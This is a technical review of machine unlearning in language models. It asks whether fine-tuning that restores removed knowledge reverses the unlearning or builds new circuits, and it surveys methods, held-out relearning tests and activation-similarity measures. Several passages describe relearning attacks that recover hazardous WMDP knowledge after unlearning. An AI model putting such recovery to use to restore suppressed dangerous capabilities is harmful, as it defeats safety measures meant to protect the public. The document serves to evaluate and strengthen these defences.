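# Does relearning undo unlearning inside the model, or build new circuits?

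## Unlearning, relearning and the two explanations of recovery

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen part of its training data. The reasons for doing this include privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their data deleted, publishers' objections to models that recite their books, and the risk that some of what a language model learns could help someone build a weapon. In large language models, a short round of further training usually brings back much of the removed material, sometimes even when the new training text does not contain it. Researchers call this relearning. Relearning may restore the model's original internal computation or build a different one that gives the same answers, and test scores would be the same in either case.

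### Four models and their activations

An unlearning method turns the fully trained *original model* into the *unlearned model*. Later fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) turns the unlearned model into the *relearned model*. The *forget set* is the data whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* is the data that the model should still handle as before. A *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of unlearning as a statistical match between the unlearned model and the retrained one.

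Almost nobody can check that match for a large language model, because retraining costs too much. Retraining is practical for small networks and for benchmarks such as TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. In these benchmarks, a model learns the facts by fine-tuning, so researchers only need to repeat the fine-tuning with some of the authors left out.

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it carries a long vector, the *residual stream*. Each layer adds to this vector through attention, which moves information between positions, and through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *Activations* are the vectors that the layers compute for a given input. Researchers can read them from the residual stream or from an MLP's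 output before it joins the stream. The choice matters because the stream is a sum of many contributions, so one MLP's output can return to its old value while the stream as a whole stays displaced. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses h_o, h_u and h_r for the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models at the same place for the same input.

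### How the unlearning methods act

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction loss, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set by minimising the average of log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the forget-set text y after the prompt x. Developers hope this will reverse the original training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this objective has no lower bound. They show in a toy classifier that an example already driven to probability zero still contributes a gradient of constant size, so the model keeps drifting. Language models soon lose their general ability and produce gibberish. Developers therefore often add a term that keeps the loss low on the retain set, a combination called gradient difference.

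Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises the forget-set average of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p(y|x) / p_o(y|x))^β),

where p_o is the original model's probability and β a positive constant. As β goes to zero the gradient becomes that of gradient ascent. At any larger β the loss has a lower bound, and the push fades once the model gives the text much less probability than the original model did.

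*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced representation misdirection (RMU) along with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For each token in the forget set, RMU minimises ‖h − c·u‖², where h is the current activation at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random unit vector and c is a scaling coefficient. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) specifies that each element of u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A second term penalises any change in the activations on retain-set text. *The WMDP Benchmark* found that it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and update the weights of that layer and the two before it.

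Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that a random target is unnecessary. Their loss is the cosine similarity between the current activation and h_o, which training lowers to zero and no further, so the new activation ends up at right angles to the old one. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, noticed that cosine similarity also falls when training adds a large unrelated vector and leaves the original component in place. Their variant, MLP breaking, instead uses the dot product, which an unrelated vector cannot lower, and applies it to MLP outputs before they join the residual stream.

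These differences affect how to interpret later measurements. Gradient ascent and NPO constrain only the model's output, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) notes for NPO, so any shift in the activations is a by-product of the optimisation. RMU and circuit breaking explicitly train the model to shift its activations. A shift in activations on forget-set text is therefore expected after RMU, and is weak evidence that the facts have been removed from the weights.

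### Relearning, and why the data matter

The obvious experiment is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and count the steps until the answers return. Xu and colleagues, who allow a relearning set no larger than the forget set, find that forget-set data restore the model fastest, while retain-set or unrelated text works more slowly. But the forget set contains the answers, so a model that had never seen the facts would also improve when trained on it, without recovering anything.

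Two 2024 papers addressed this difficulty. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticized earlier work for relearning on text that directly answered some of the test questions. One group, for example, had used the first three Harry Potter books and then asked about Harry's friends. Hu, Fu and colleagues required the relearning text to be related to the unlearned material but insufficient to supply it, and called this *benign relearning*. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs that mentioned only some of an author's books. The model again produced the title of a book absent from those pairs. The success rate exceeded 70% after brief unlearning and fell with longer unlearning. It also dropped after more than 40 steps of relearning, regardless of how long the unlearning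 had lasted.

With WMDP the relearning text consisted of general paragraphs based on public articles. On a ten-point scale of answer quality, with a language model as judge, a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2. Here a sceptic might say that general biology makes specific biology easier to work out. Hu and colleagues' most controlled experiment leaves less room for that. They trained a model to memorise strings of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned until the model never produced the pair, and fine-tuned on strings that broke off at "Anthony". With seven repetitions of the pair in the original training data, "Mark" came back in every test after 17 steps. With three it came back in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Even gibberish as relearning text brought 9% success, from a starting point of zero. Gibberish cannot have taught the model which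 name follows Anthony. (Later work, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), attributes much of the effect to likeness of sentence form between the relearning text and the forget set.)

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began from a definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by guesswork, say whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the weights would have come out no predictably different had the true answer been the other one. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. One cannot compute that quantity for a real model, so they approximated it with what this literature now treats as the standard *held-out relearning test*:

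1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some does not help with the rest.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on one part, T.
4. Measure accuracy on the other part, V.

Any knowledge of the facts in V that returns cannot have come from T. Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. They unlearned on plain prose, then fine-tuned and tested with multiple-choice questions. The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. For facts from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, the rate exceeded 88% with every method.

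The results differed for facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning. On invented birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high after RMU but fell below 35% after the other two methods. Guessing among four answer choices already scores 25%, so if the original model answers nearly every question correctly, a rate below 35% means that the model recovered almost none of the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, so later training can easily reverse the change. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but if they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU make unlearning methods look more effective than they are.

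The birthdays also served as a control. A model that had never been taught them reached at most 31.2% on V after fine-tuning on T, as expected if the facts are independent. Measurements of relearning speed usually lack such a baseline. The number of steps it takes for the answers to return, say 50, doesn't by itself show whether the facts had been hidden or removed, partly because some defences merely slow fine-tuning down.

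The test remains useful for newer unlearning methods. Xiao and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered accuracy to 28.7%, and fine-tuning on the other facts raised it to 54.6%. MLP breaking lowered accuracy to 27.3%, and the same fine-tuning raised it to 55.8%.

A failed recovery is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger concede that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, so that fine-tuning on T would not recover V even though V was still there. Successful recovery also has a rival, or at least more specific, explanation. Sondej and Yang found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. They think much of what unlearning breaks is general machinery that many facts share, and that fine-tuning on T repairs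 it because T depends on it too. That would explain why independent facts recover together, though it still assumes that whatever was specific to V had survived in the weights.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that fine-tuning changes the parameters and so produces a new model instead of testing the unlearned one. The paper's alternative method changes only the prompt and still recovers some of the supposedly lost knowledge. The objection is strong against careless claims about what the unlearned model contained, but much weaker against the held-out test with a never-taught control. It doesn't apply to a study of how the relearned model works, because the new model is what that study examines.

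### The rival explanations

*Reversal* is recovery in which the activations on forget-set inputs move back towards those of the original model. Unlearning moved them from h_o to h_u, and relearning brings them to h_r, which is close to h_o. The weights need not return to their old values, since different weights can compute the same activations. A *new circuit* is a set of components or directions in activation space that produces the recovered behaviour but that the original model did not use for that behaviour. In a *mixture*, relearning reverses part of the displacement and new computation produces the rest of the recovered behaviour, perhaps with the two occurring in different layers.

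The fine-tuning data may also have taught the model the content afresh. This is compatible with any of these possibilities, because it concerns where the information came from, not how the model now computes with it. The new training could restore the old activations or produce different ones.

| Explanation | Activations on forget-set inputs | Speed of recovery | Facts absent from the fine-tuning data |
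|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal of a suppression | Return towards the original model's | Faster than in a model never taught the facts | Return, if one displacement hid many facts together |
| New circuit | Stay displaced or move somewhere new while the answers recover | Slow if the circuit must store the facts; possibly fast if it only reaches facts still in the weights | Return only if the circuit reaches facts still in the weights |
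| Mixture | Return in part, with further movement in other directions | Anywhere between | Return in part or in full, depending on what survived |
| Content taught afresh | Either pattern | No faster than in a model never taught the facts | Stay at the level of a never-taught model |

Some evidence supports the table's prediction about speed. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that had learned one language and then lost it while learning another, like a child adopted abroad. These models relearned the first language in fewer steps than control models did. The advantage shrank most when the experimenters spliced out the earliest layers, which suggests that something left over in those layers was responsible. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that unlearned language models recover knowledge in fewer fine-tuning steps when it remains more accessible after unlearning (rank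 correlation −0.70), although the accessibility measure does not predict which facts will return.

Speed and held-out recovery mainly help distinguish surviving information from new teaching. They are much weaker evidence of whether relearning reversed the unlearning or built a new circuit, because a new circuit may draw on information that survived. Quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that a suppression was lifted, though *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) interprets its fast-recovering models in much this way. Sondej and Yang describe a 2024 finding by Lo and colleagues that a model which had lost certain neurons quickly relearned by repurposing others of similar meaning, apparently without returning to the old arrangement.

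A stress test by Deeb and Roger illustrates this ambiguity. They taught a model invented birthdays while holding the second half of its layers fixed, then unlearned some of the birthdays while holding the first half fixed. The facts therefore had to remain in the early layers, with the suppression in the later ones. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and fine-tuning on some of them quickly raised it to 83%. Fine-tuning may have removed the suppression in the later layers, or it may have left the suppression in place and built a way around it. Both explanations are consistent with the 83% accuracy, and only the activations in the later layers could distinguish them.

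Activations also need careful interpretation. A transformer computes its word probabilities from the last layer's residual stream, so if that final step has hardly changed, the model can't recover correct answers unless part of the last layer's activations return. Return in the middle layers is more informative, because the relearning loss is ordinarily just the next-token prediction loss and has no term that refers to h_o. Movement in a new direction can also be misleading. Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning also trains the model on multiple-choice questions, and practice with that format may shift activations without contributing to the recovered facts. Evidence for a new circuit therefore has to show that the circuit produces the answers.

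A retrained model, where one exists, provides the missing control for activations, much as the never-taught model does for accuracy. One can fine-tune it on the same relearning data and measure how much closer its activations move to those of the original model. Surviving traces of the forget set cannot explain this movement, so only the additional movement in the relearned model counts as evidence that relearning reversed a suppression.

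## Measuring whether activations return

Each model computes a vector for every layer and token of a text, so even a short passage yields thousands of triples h_o, h_u and h_r. Researchers condense these into a few scores. Some compare the three vectors directly, by angle, length or distance. Others compare whole sets of activations. For example, centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. The scores can disagree so much that a relearned model looks fully restored on one but hardly closer to the original on another.

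### Recording comparable activations

The recording takes four steps:

1. Choose passages from the forget set, passages from the retain set and some unrelated text, all absent from the relearning data.
2. Give every model exactly the same tokens.
3. Read the activations at the same layers and token positions in each model, either from the residual stream or from the MLP outputs.
4. Score each layer separately, and average over layers afterwards if at all.

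Measuring activations on passages from the relearning data would be misleading, because fine-tuning trains the model on those exact tokens. Deeb and Roger kept their test facts out of the fine-tuning data for a similar reason. The models being compared also have to be given the same tokens, because activations depend on everything earlier in the text. If each model wrote its own answer, the activations would diverge after the first different word.

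The choice of token position also matters. In "The World Health Organization dates from", the model has to produce the year at the last token. An average over a whole page mixes such tokens with many others that have little to do with the facts, so it can hide a displacement that affects only a few positions.

Measuring activations on retain-set and unrelated text as well shows whether a change is specific to the forget set, so Xu and colleagues compute their scores on all three. In one of their gradient-ascent experiments on Qwen3-14B, unlearning displaced the activations by 40.4 units on forget-set text and by 48.2 on retain-set text. Someone who looked only at the forget set might have mistaken this general damage for targeted forgetting. Likewise, if relearning moves the activations on unrelated text as far as on forget-set text, and in the same direction, the movement probably has little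 to do with the recovered facts.

### The noise floor

If the same unlearned model is fine-tuned twice on the same data with different random seeds, the two relearned models will have slightly different activations, partly because they see the examples in a different order. The distance between their activations is the *noise floor*. A gap between h_r and h_o that is no larger than this could be due to chance, so it isn't evidence of an incomplete return. The displacement caused by unlearning, ‖h_o − h_u‖, also has to be well above the floor. Otherwise unlearning has barely changed the activations, and a fraction with that displacement in its denominator can take almost any value.

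Fine-tuning also has systematic effects. Training on multiple-choice questions would shift the original model's activations too, so even a perfect reversal might not end exactly at h_o. A simple control is to fine-tune the original model on the relearning data and also measure the distance to this fine-tuned version. Deeb and Roger make the same correction for accuracy in their recovery rate.

Two runs give only one estimate of the floor. Xu and colleagues repeated some experiments on the model Yi-6B with four seeds, and also shuffled the order of the unlearning requests. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the displacement on forget-set text averaged 11.5 after unlearning, with a standard deviation of 6.2, and 1.4 after relearning. These averages suggest a clear return, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.7 to 21.4 after unlearning, 0.2 to 2.6 after relearning). Comparing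 each relearned model with the unlearned model it came from would be more informative, since much of the spread probably reflects how far unlearning went in each run.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, estimated the floor using image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. They trained ten without one class of picture, changing only the seed, and computed each score for every pair to see how much legitimate models can differ. They then resampled the ten networks 10,000 times to check how reliably the resulting range excluded a given unlearned model. CKA between two retrained networks ran from about 0.78 to 0.84 on the missing class and from 0.91 to 0.94 on the other classes. So an unlearned model that scores 0.8 against a retrained one on the missing class is as close to it as another retrained network would be, though 0.8 might look poor in isolation.

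Even ten models leave some doubt. An eleventh retrained network, used as a control, passed on five of the six scores but was inconclusive on the sixth, the direction of the average shift on the missing class. Yong and colleagues treat a value inside the range only as a failure to detect a difference, which seems right. Their numbers don't carry over to relearning in language models. Two fine-tuning runs that start from the same weights should end much closer together than two networks trained separately, so the floor for relearning should be tighter.

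### Direction, length and return

Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the dot product of two vectors and ‖a‖ for the length, or norm, of a. Two scores compare the relearned activation with the original one:

cosine similarity = ⟨h_r, h_o⟩ / (‖h_r‖ · ‖h_o‖)

norm ratio = ‖h_r‖ / ‖h_o‖

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The norm ratio compares only the vectors' lengths, which don't affect cosine similarity. Neither formula includes h_u, so one has to compute both measures for the unlearned model too. If the cosine similarity was already 0.94 before relearning, a value of 0.95 afterwards is little evidence that the activations returned.

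The *reversal fraction* includes the starting point:

reversal fraction = ⟨h_r − h_u, h_o − h_u⟩ / ‖h_o − h_u‖²

It measures how far relearning moves the activation along the line from h_u back to h_o, as a fraction of the distance between them. The value is 0 if the activation doesn't move along that line and 1 if it moves the full distance. A value above 1 means the activation has overshot, and a negative value means it has moved further away.

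Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, use a related score, the *parallel fraction*. They apply it to the weights of small networks, but the formula works equally well for activations. Let d = h_r − h_u be the relearning movement and d∥ the part of it that lies along the line through h_u and h_o. Then

parallel fraction = ‖d∥‖ / ‖d‖.

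This is the share of the movement's length that lies along the line, regardless of the movement's size, so even a tiny step straight towards h_o scores 1.

A three-dimensional example shows how these scores can differ. Let h_o = (3, 4, 0) and h_u = (3, 0, 0), so unlearning has set the second coordinate to zero and the displacement has length 4. The table gives several possible results of relearning. The last column is ‖h_r − h_o‖ divided by ‖h_u − h_o‖, the remaining distance from h_o as a fraction of the distance before relearning.

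| h_r | Cosine with h_o | Norm ratio | Reversal fraction | Parallel fraction | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), no change | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | undefined | 1.00 |
| (3, 3.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| (3, 0.4, 4) | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.35 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| (3, −2, 0) | 0.06 | 0.72 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

With h_r = (3, 3.6, 0), relearning has restored nine tenths of the lost coordinate, and all the scores agree.

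With h_r = (3, 0.4, 4), the norm returns to about 5, but almost all of the change is in the third coordinate, which the original model did not use for this input. The cosine with h_o is lower than before relearning, and h_r is further from h_o than the unlearned activation was. If the model now answered correctly, this would be the pattern to expect from a new circuit, though the activations alone don't show what the third coordinate does.

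With h_r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction is exactly right, so the cosine is 1, but the vector has only a fifth of its original length. It is as far from h_o as h_u was. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP block, so the next block would receive almost the same input as in the original model. But the block adds its output to the unscaled stream, and relative to that stream the output would be five times as large as before. A study needs to report both the cosine and the norm, because the cosine does not show this change in length and the norm does not show the wrong direction in (3, 0.4, 4).

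The parallel fraction doesn't show which way relearning moved an activation along the line on which unlearning moved it. At (3, −2, 0), relearning has pushed the activation further from the original along that line, but the parallel fraction is still 1 because it is a ratio of two lengths and has no sign. Kodama and colleagues interpret a high value as evidence that recovery reverses the erasure, but that interpretation also requires the direction of the movement, which the reversal fraction includes.

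The reversal fraction has the opposite weakness, since movement at right angles to the line doesn't affect it. The activation (3, 4, 40) would have a reversal fraction of exactly 1 and a cosine with h_o of only 0.12. If s is the length of this sideways movement divided by ‖h_o − h_u‖, Pythagoras gives

(remaining distance)² = (1 − reversal fraction)² + s².

A reversal fraction near 1 therefore shows a full return only when s is close to the noise floor.

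The number of dimensions also affects what counts as a high parallel fraction. A movement in a random direction has an average parallel fraction of 0.42 in four dimensions, but about 0.012 in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Kodama and colleagues compute the score on short vectors, which have four entries in the setting where they tuned their methods. A score of 0.4 there would be no better than chance, though their results are far higher. In a language model, 0.4 would be strong evidence that relearning moves the activations along the old line, but it would not show how far or in which direction they move along it.

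### Many inputs and a few large coordinates

A forget set contains many inputs, and the method of combining them can change the result. Averaging the reversal fraction over inputs gives too much weight to inputs whose activations unlearning barely displaced, because their denominators are close to zero. It is safer to sum the numerators and denominators separately, then divide. Computing the fraction for each direction in activation space also shows which directions return first.

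Yong and colleagues instead average the activations and compare the mean shifts. This reduces noise, but displacements in opposite directions cancel. If an unlearning method trains the model to answer each question with a different wrong answer, the activations might move far in many directions while the mean stays almost where it was. The mean shift would then suggest that unlearning had changed very little and that relearning had nothing to reverse.

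Very large coordinates can dominate any of these scores. Language models often have a few coordinates that are hundreds of times larger than the rest. For example, if two 4,096-entry vectors both have 1,000 in the same position, and every other entry is 1 in the first vector and −1 in the second, their cosine similarity is 0.99 even though 4,095 entries have opposite signs. The reversal fraction is safer when the large coordinate stays constant, because subtracting h_u removes it. If the large coordinate changes, it determines almost the whole fraction. One can check for this by recomputing each score without the largest coordinates, or after dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the original model.

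Some differences in activations have no effect on what a model does. Yong and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If the final layer maps a certain vector to zero, adding that vector to every forget-set activation leaves all the outputs unchanged. They use the result to argue that matching outputs don't establish matching activations. It also means that if activations return only partly, the remaining difference may not matter, since it may lie in directions that don't affect later layers.

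### Principal components

Xu and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA). For a given layer and set of inputs, PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation. In the original model, these directions are labeled c₁ and c₂. *PCA similarity* is the cosine of the angle between c₁ and the corresponding direction in the unlearned or relearned model.

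*PCA shift* tracks the centre of the activations. Let m_o be the original model's mean activation at the layer and m the mean for the model under comparison. The shift has two coordinates:

Δ₁ = ⟨m − m_o, c₁⟩ and Δ₂ = ⟨m − m_o, c₂⟩.

(For plots, Xu and colleagues use the position along c₂ instead of the difference, which doesn't affect the distance between two models.) The *mean PCA distance* is the average of √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²) over all layers. The figures above for Qwen3-14B and Yi-6B use this measure of displacement. If the activations return, it should fall back towards zero.

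A negative PCA similarity can mislead because the sign of a principal direction is arbitrary; c₁ and −c₁ describe the same line of variation. Xu and colleagues interpret a similarity near −1 as a flip in direction, but it may only reflect which sign the software returned. The magnitude of the similarity can also mislead. Their theoretical analysis implies that c₁ is stable only if it accounts for clearly more variation than c₂. When the two are nearly tied, a minor change in the activations can rotate c₁ by 90 degrees. When a single large coordinate dominates the variation, c₁ barely moves and the similarity remains near 1 however the other coordinates change. PCA also subtracts the mean before finding directions, so shifting all the activations by the same vector doesn't affect the similarity. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using similarity and shift together.

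The mean PCA distance does detect such a shift, but only the part that lies within a plane. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a displacement in a random direction has on average only about 2% of its length in any given plane. A new circuit that writes to directions the original model hardly used could leave the distance near zero. Since the distance depends on the mean activation, displacements that differ from input to input can also cancel out, as they can in Yong and colleagues' mean shift. Activations tend to grow longer in later layers, so those layers usually contribute most to the average.

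The distance has no natural scale either, so it can't be compared across models. After gradient ascent at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a mean PCA distance of 1.8 on forget-set text and a forget-set accuracy of 0.1%. At the same setting, Qwen3-14B moved much farther, with a distance of 25.9, but forgot much less, with an accuracy of 75.2%. Within one model, the ratio of the distance after relearning to the distance after unlearning is more useful, though it still covers only two directions.

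### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks, building on earlier work in statistics. Put the original model's activations in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Do the same for the other model in Y, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA, the usual version, is

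CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An equivalent definition is easier to picture. XXᵀ is a table with the dot product of every pair of inputs, so it records which inputs the model treats as similar. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare networks that started from different random weights. In such networks, neuron 17 of one has no particular relation to neuron 17 of the other, even if both networks have learned much the same thing. Reordering the neurons, or more generally rotating the activation space, should therefore not change a useful index. CKA meets this requirement, and multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change it either. With these properties, CKA could match corresponding layers in separately trained networks where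 earlier indexes failed.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues against using an index that ignores every invertible linear transformation, including those that stretch some directions more than others. It proves that such an index is useless when the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, because the index then gives the same result for almost any pair of representations. This condition is common in unlearning. For example, one activation for each of Deeb and Roger's 785 pretraining facts would give far fewer inputs than the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3 8B's residual stream.

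In a relearning experiment, the original, unlearned and relearned models descend from the same weights, so their neurons already correspond. If relearning leaves the activations rotated relative to the original, a useful measure should detect the difference, but CKA still gives 1. *POUR* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image models, presents CKA's invariances as an advantage because they make the score stable across training runs. It adds that CKA hardly changes under the mild stretching of individual channels that local unlearning updates often cause. This insensitivity is a drawback when testing whether relearning undid such an update.

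Because CKA subtracts the column means, adding a fixed vector to all the activations also leaves it unchanged. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes forget-set activations towards a fixed target vector c·u. If RMU moved each activation nine tenths of the way to the target in a straight line, the differences between inputs would shrink to a tenth of their original size but keep the same pattern. CKA between the original and unlearned models would be exactly 1, so it couldn't show any return when relearning brought the activations back. Real RMU doesn't move activations so neatly, but the example shows that a CKA near 1 is compatible with a very large displacement.

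#### Why values near 1 are hard to interpret

Small changes in the table of dot products have very little effect on CKA. *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on identifying copied language models, proves that if the table changes by a proportion ε, CKA falls by at most 2ε². In one example, a model made by merging variants of Llama-2-7B differed from the original by 5.6% on this measure, and the CKA was 0.9992. A geometric argument gives a tighter bound: for ε below 1, CKA is at least √(1 − ε²). A change of 30% can therefore lower CKA to about 0.95 at worst.

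*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a similar result for changes in activations, and notes that identical CKA values don't imply identical activations. Xu and colleagues give a looser limit, in which CKA falls in proportion to the change instead of its square. A rise from 0.98 to 0.995 may therefore correspond to a substantial return of the activations, which would be missed if CKA were reported to one decimal place, because both values round to 1.0.

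CKA can also be high because there are too few inputs. If two models' activations were independent random noise, with many more dimensions than inputs, the vectors for any two inputs would be almost at right angles. Each model's table of similarities between inputs would then have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so the two tables would look alike. For n inputs and p dimensions, CKA would be roughly p / (p + n). With 785 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.84, even though the models have nothing in common. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but it always raises the score.

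*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with this problem. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) offers an earlier remedy, an unbiased estimate whose value doesn't depend on batch size. Researchers who use the original formula should at least keep the number of inputs fixed across comparisons. Using more inputs also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models stabilised at about 10,000 images. Few forget sets contain that many separate facts, and counting every token as an input only partly solves the problem, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

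#### Large changes in CKA without a change in function

Conversely, a low CKA does not show that the model computes something different. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) constructs a counterexample by copying a representation that occupies k dimensions and adding strong random noise to the copy in many other directions. Later layers need not use those directions, so the network's function can stay the same. But the noise dominates the copy's table of dot products, so for P inputs the CKA between the original and the copy falls to about √(k/P) or less. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that limit is about 0.1.

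A single unusual input can have a similar effect, because CKA depends on squared dot products and one very distant point outweighs all the others. Moving one example's activation far enough can bring CKA between otherwise identical representations almost to zero. For 1,000 inputs spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the score would approach 0.01, even though 999 of the activations had not moved.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) studied the problem more systematically in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They found that one can often easily manipulate the CKA value without substantially changing how the model behaves, and they urge caution with such measures. Their finding doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning produces these distortions. But language models do have very large coordinates in their activations, and relearning could alter these without affecting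 the answers. A low CKA after relearning is therefore weak evidence of a new circuit until one repeats the calculation without outlying tokens.

Switching to another index doesn't remove the difficulty. Yong and colleagues repeated their comparison with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which reduces each set of activations to its main directions and then finds the best linear match between them. The unlearned networks looked closer to the retrained reference under SVCCA than under CKA. The results also depended heavily on the layer. The original network, which had unlearned nothing, scored about 0.9 on CKA against a retrained one in the first three of the four layers they examined. The methods differed clearly only in the last layer before the output. A study of relearning that averaged over all four layers would have found high similarity almost regardless of what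 relearning had done.

CKA is most useful alongside the reversal fraction. Suppose CKA with the original model falls well below the noise floor after unlearning and recovers after relearning, while the reversal fraction stays near zero. The relearned model may then arrange the forget-set inputs as the original did, but along different directions in activation space. Later layers would have had to adapt to the new directions for the answers to come back. If so, copying these activations into the original model should fail to produce the answers, because its later layers are tuned to the old directions.

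## Small networks whose weights can be read

In a very small network, researchers can sometimes check a score like the reversal fraction against the truth. They can't do this in a language model because nobody knows in advance which weights hold a given fact. Kodama and colleagues trained small networks on logical formulas, made them unlearn one part of a formula, and then fine-tuned them to see whether that part came back. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) suppressed one output of a small network and looked for a minimal repair that would restore it.

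### Logical clauses in the weights

Kodama and colleagues' networks have one hidden layer and a single output. The input is a list of variables, each 1 (true) or 0 (false). The network should output "true" if at least one clause of the formula holds. A clause is a group of variables that must all be true together, such as

x₆ AND x₁₅ AND x₁₁ AND x₁₀.

The simplest formulas join four of these clauses with OR. Each clause stands for one piece of knowledge a developer might want to remove.

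*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) explains how such networks solve the task. A hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1) therefore outputs 1 if both variables are true and 0 otherwise. Trained networks use a looser version of this calculation on several neurons at once. Each clause has a set of neurons, called its code, in which all the clause's variables have positive and nearly identical weights.

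These neurons raise the output, so Kodama and colleagues call them positive neurons. Negative neurons lower the output and cancel false alarms, which arise when the true variables come from different clauses. In a negative neuron, the weights of a single clause often have mixed signs.

The codes are clear enough to read. For formulas made of two-variable clauses, Adler and colleagues paired each variable with the variable whose first-layer weights, ignoring signs, correlated most closely with its own. This almost always recovered the entire formula if the network was trained on enough data.

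### Unlearning one clause and relearning it

Kodama and colleagues compared three unlearning methods. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, fine-tunes a copy of the network on the target clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network. The third was distillation, which trains a new student network from random weights to imitate the original on data without the target clause. They tuned each method so that the network missed every input that satisfied the target clause but still detected the other clauses as well as possible.

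They then fine-tuned for up to 60 epochs on the target clause, on the other clauses or on all of them. They counted the target as recovered once the network detected 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The table gives the median number of epochs this took and, in brackets, the share of networks that never recovered the target. The last column is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the clause weights of the original and unlearned networks, for positive and negative neurons.

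| Method | Target clause only | Other clauses only | All clauses | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 (0%) | 37 (54%) | 9 (0%) | 0.000 / 0.002 |
| Distillation | 17 (0%) | never (100%) | never (100%) | 1.013 / 0.989 |
| Task vector | 10 (0%) | 14 (17%) | 10 (0%) | 0.004 / 0.017 |

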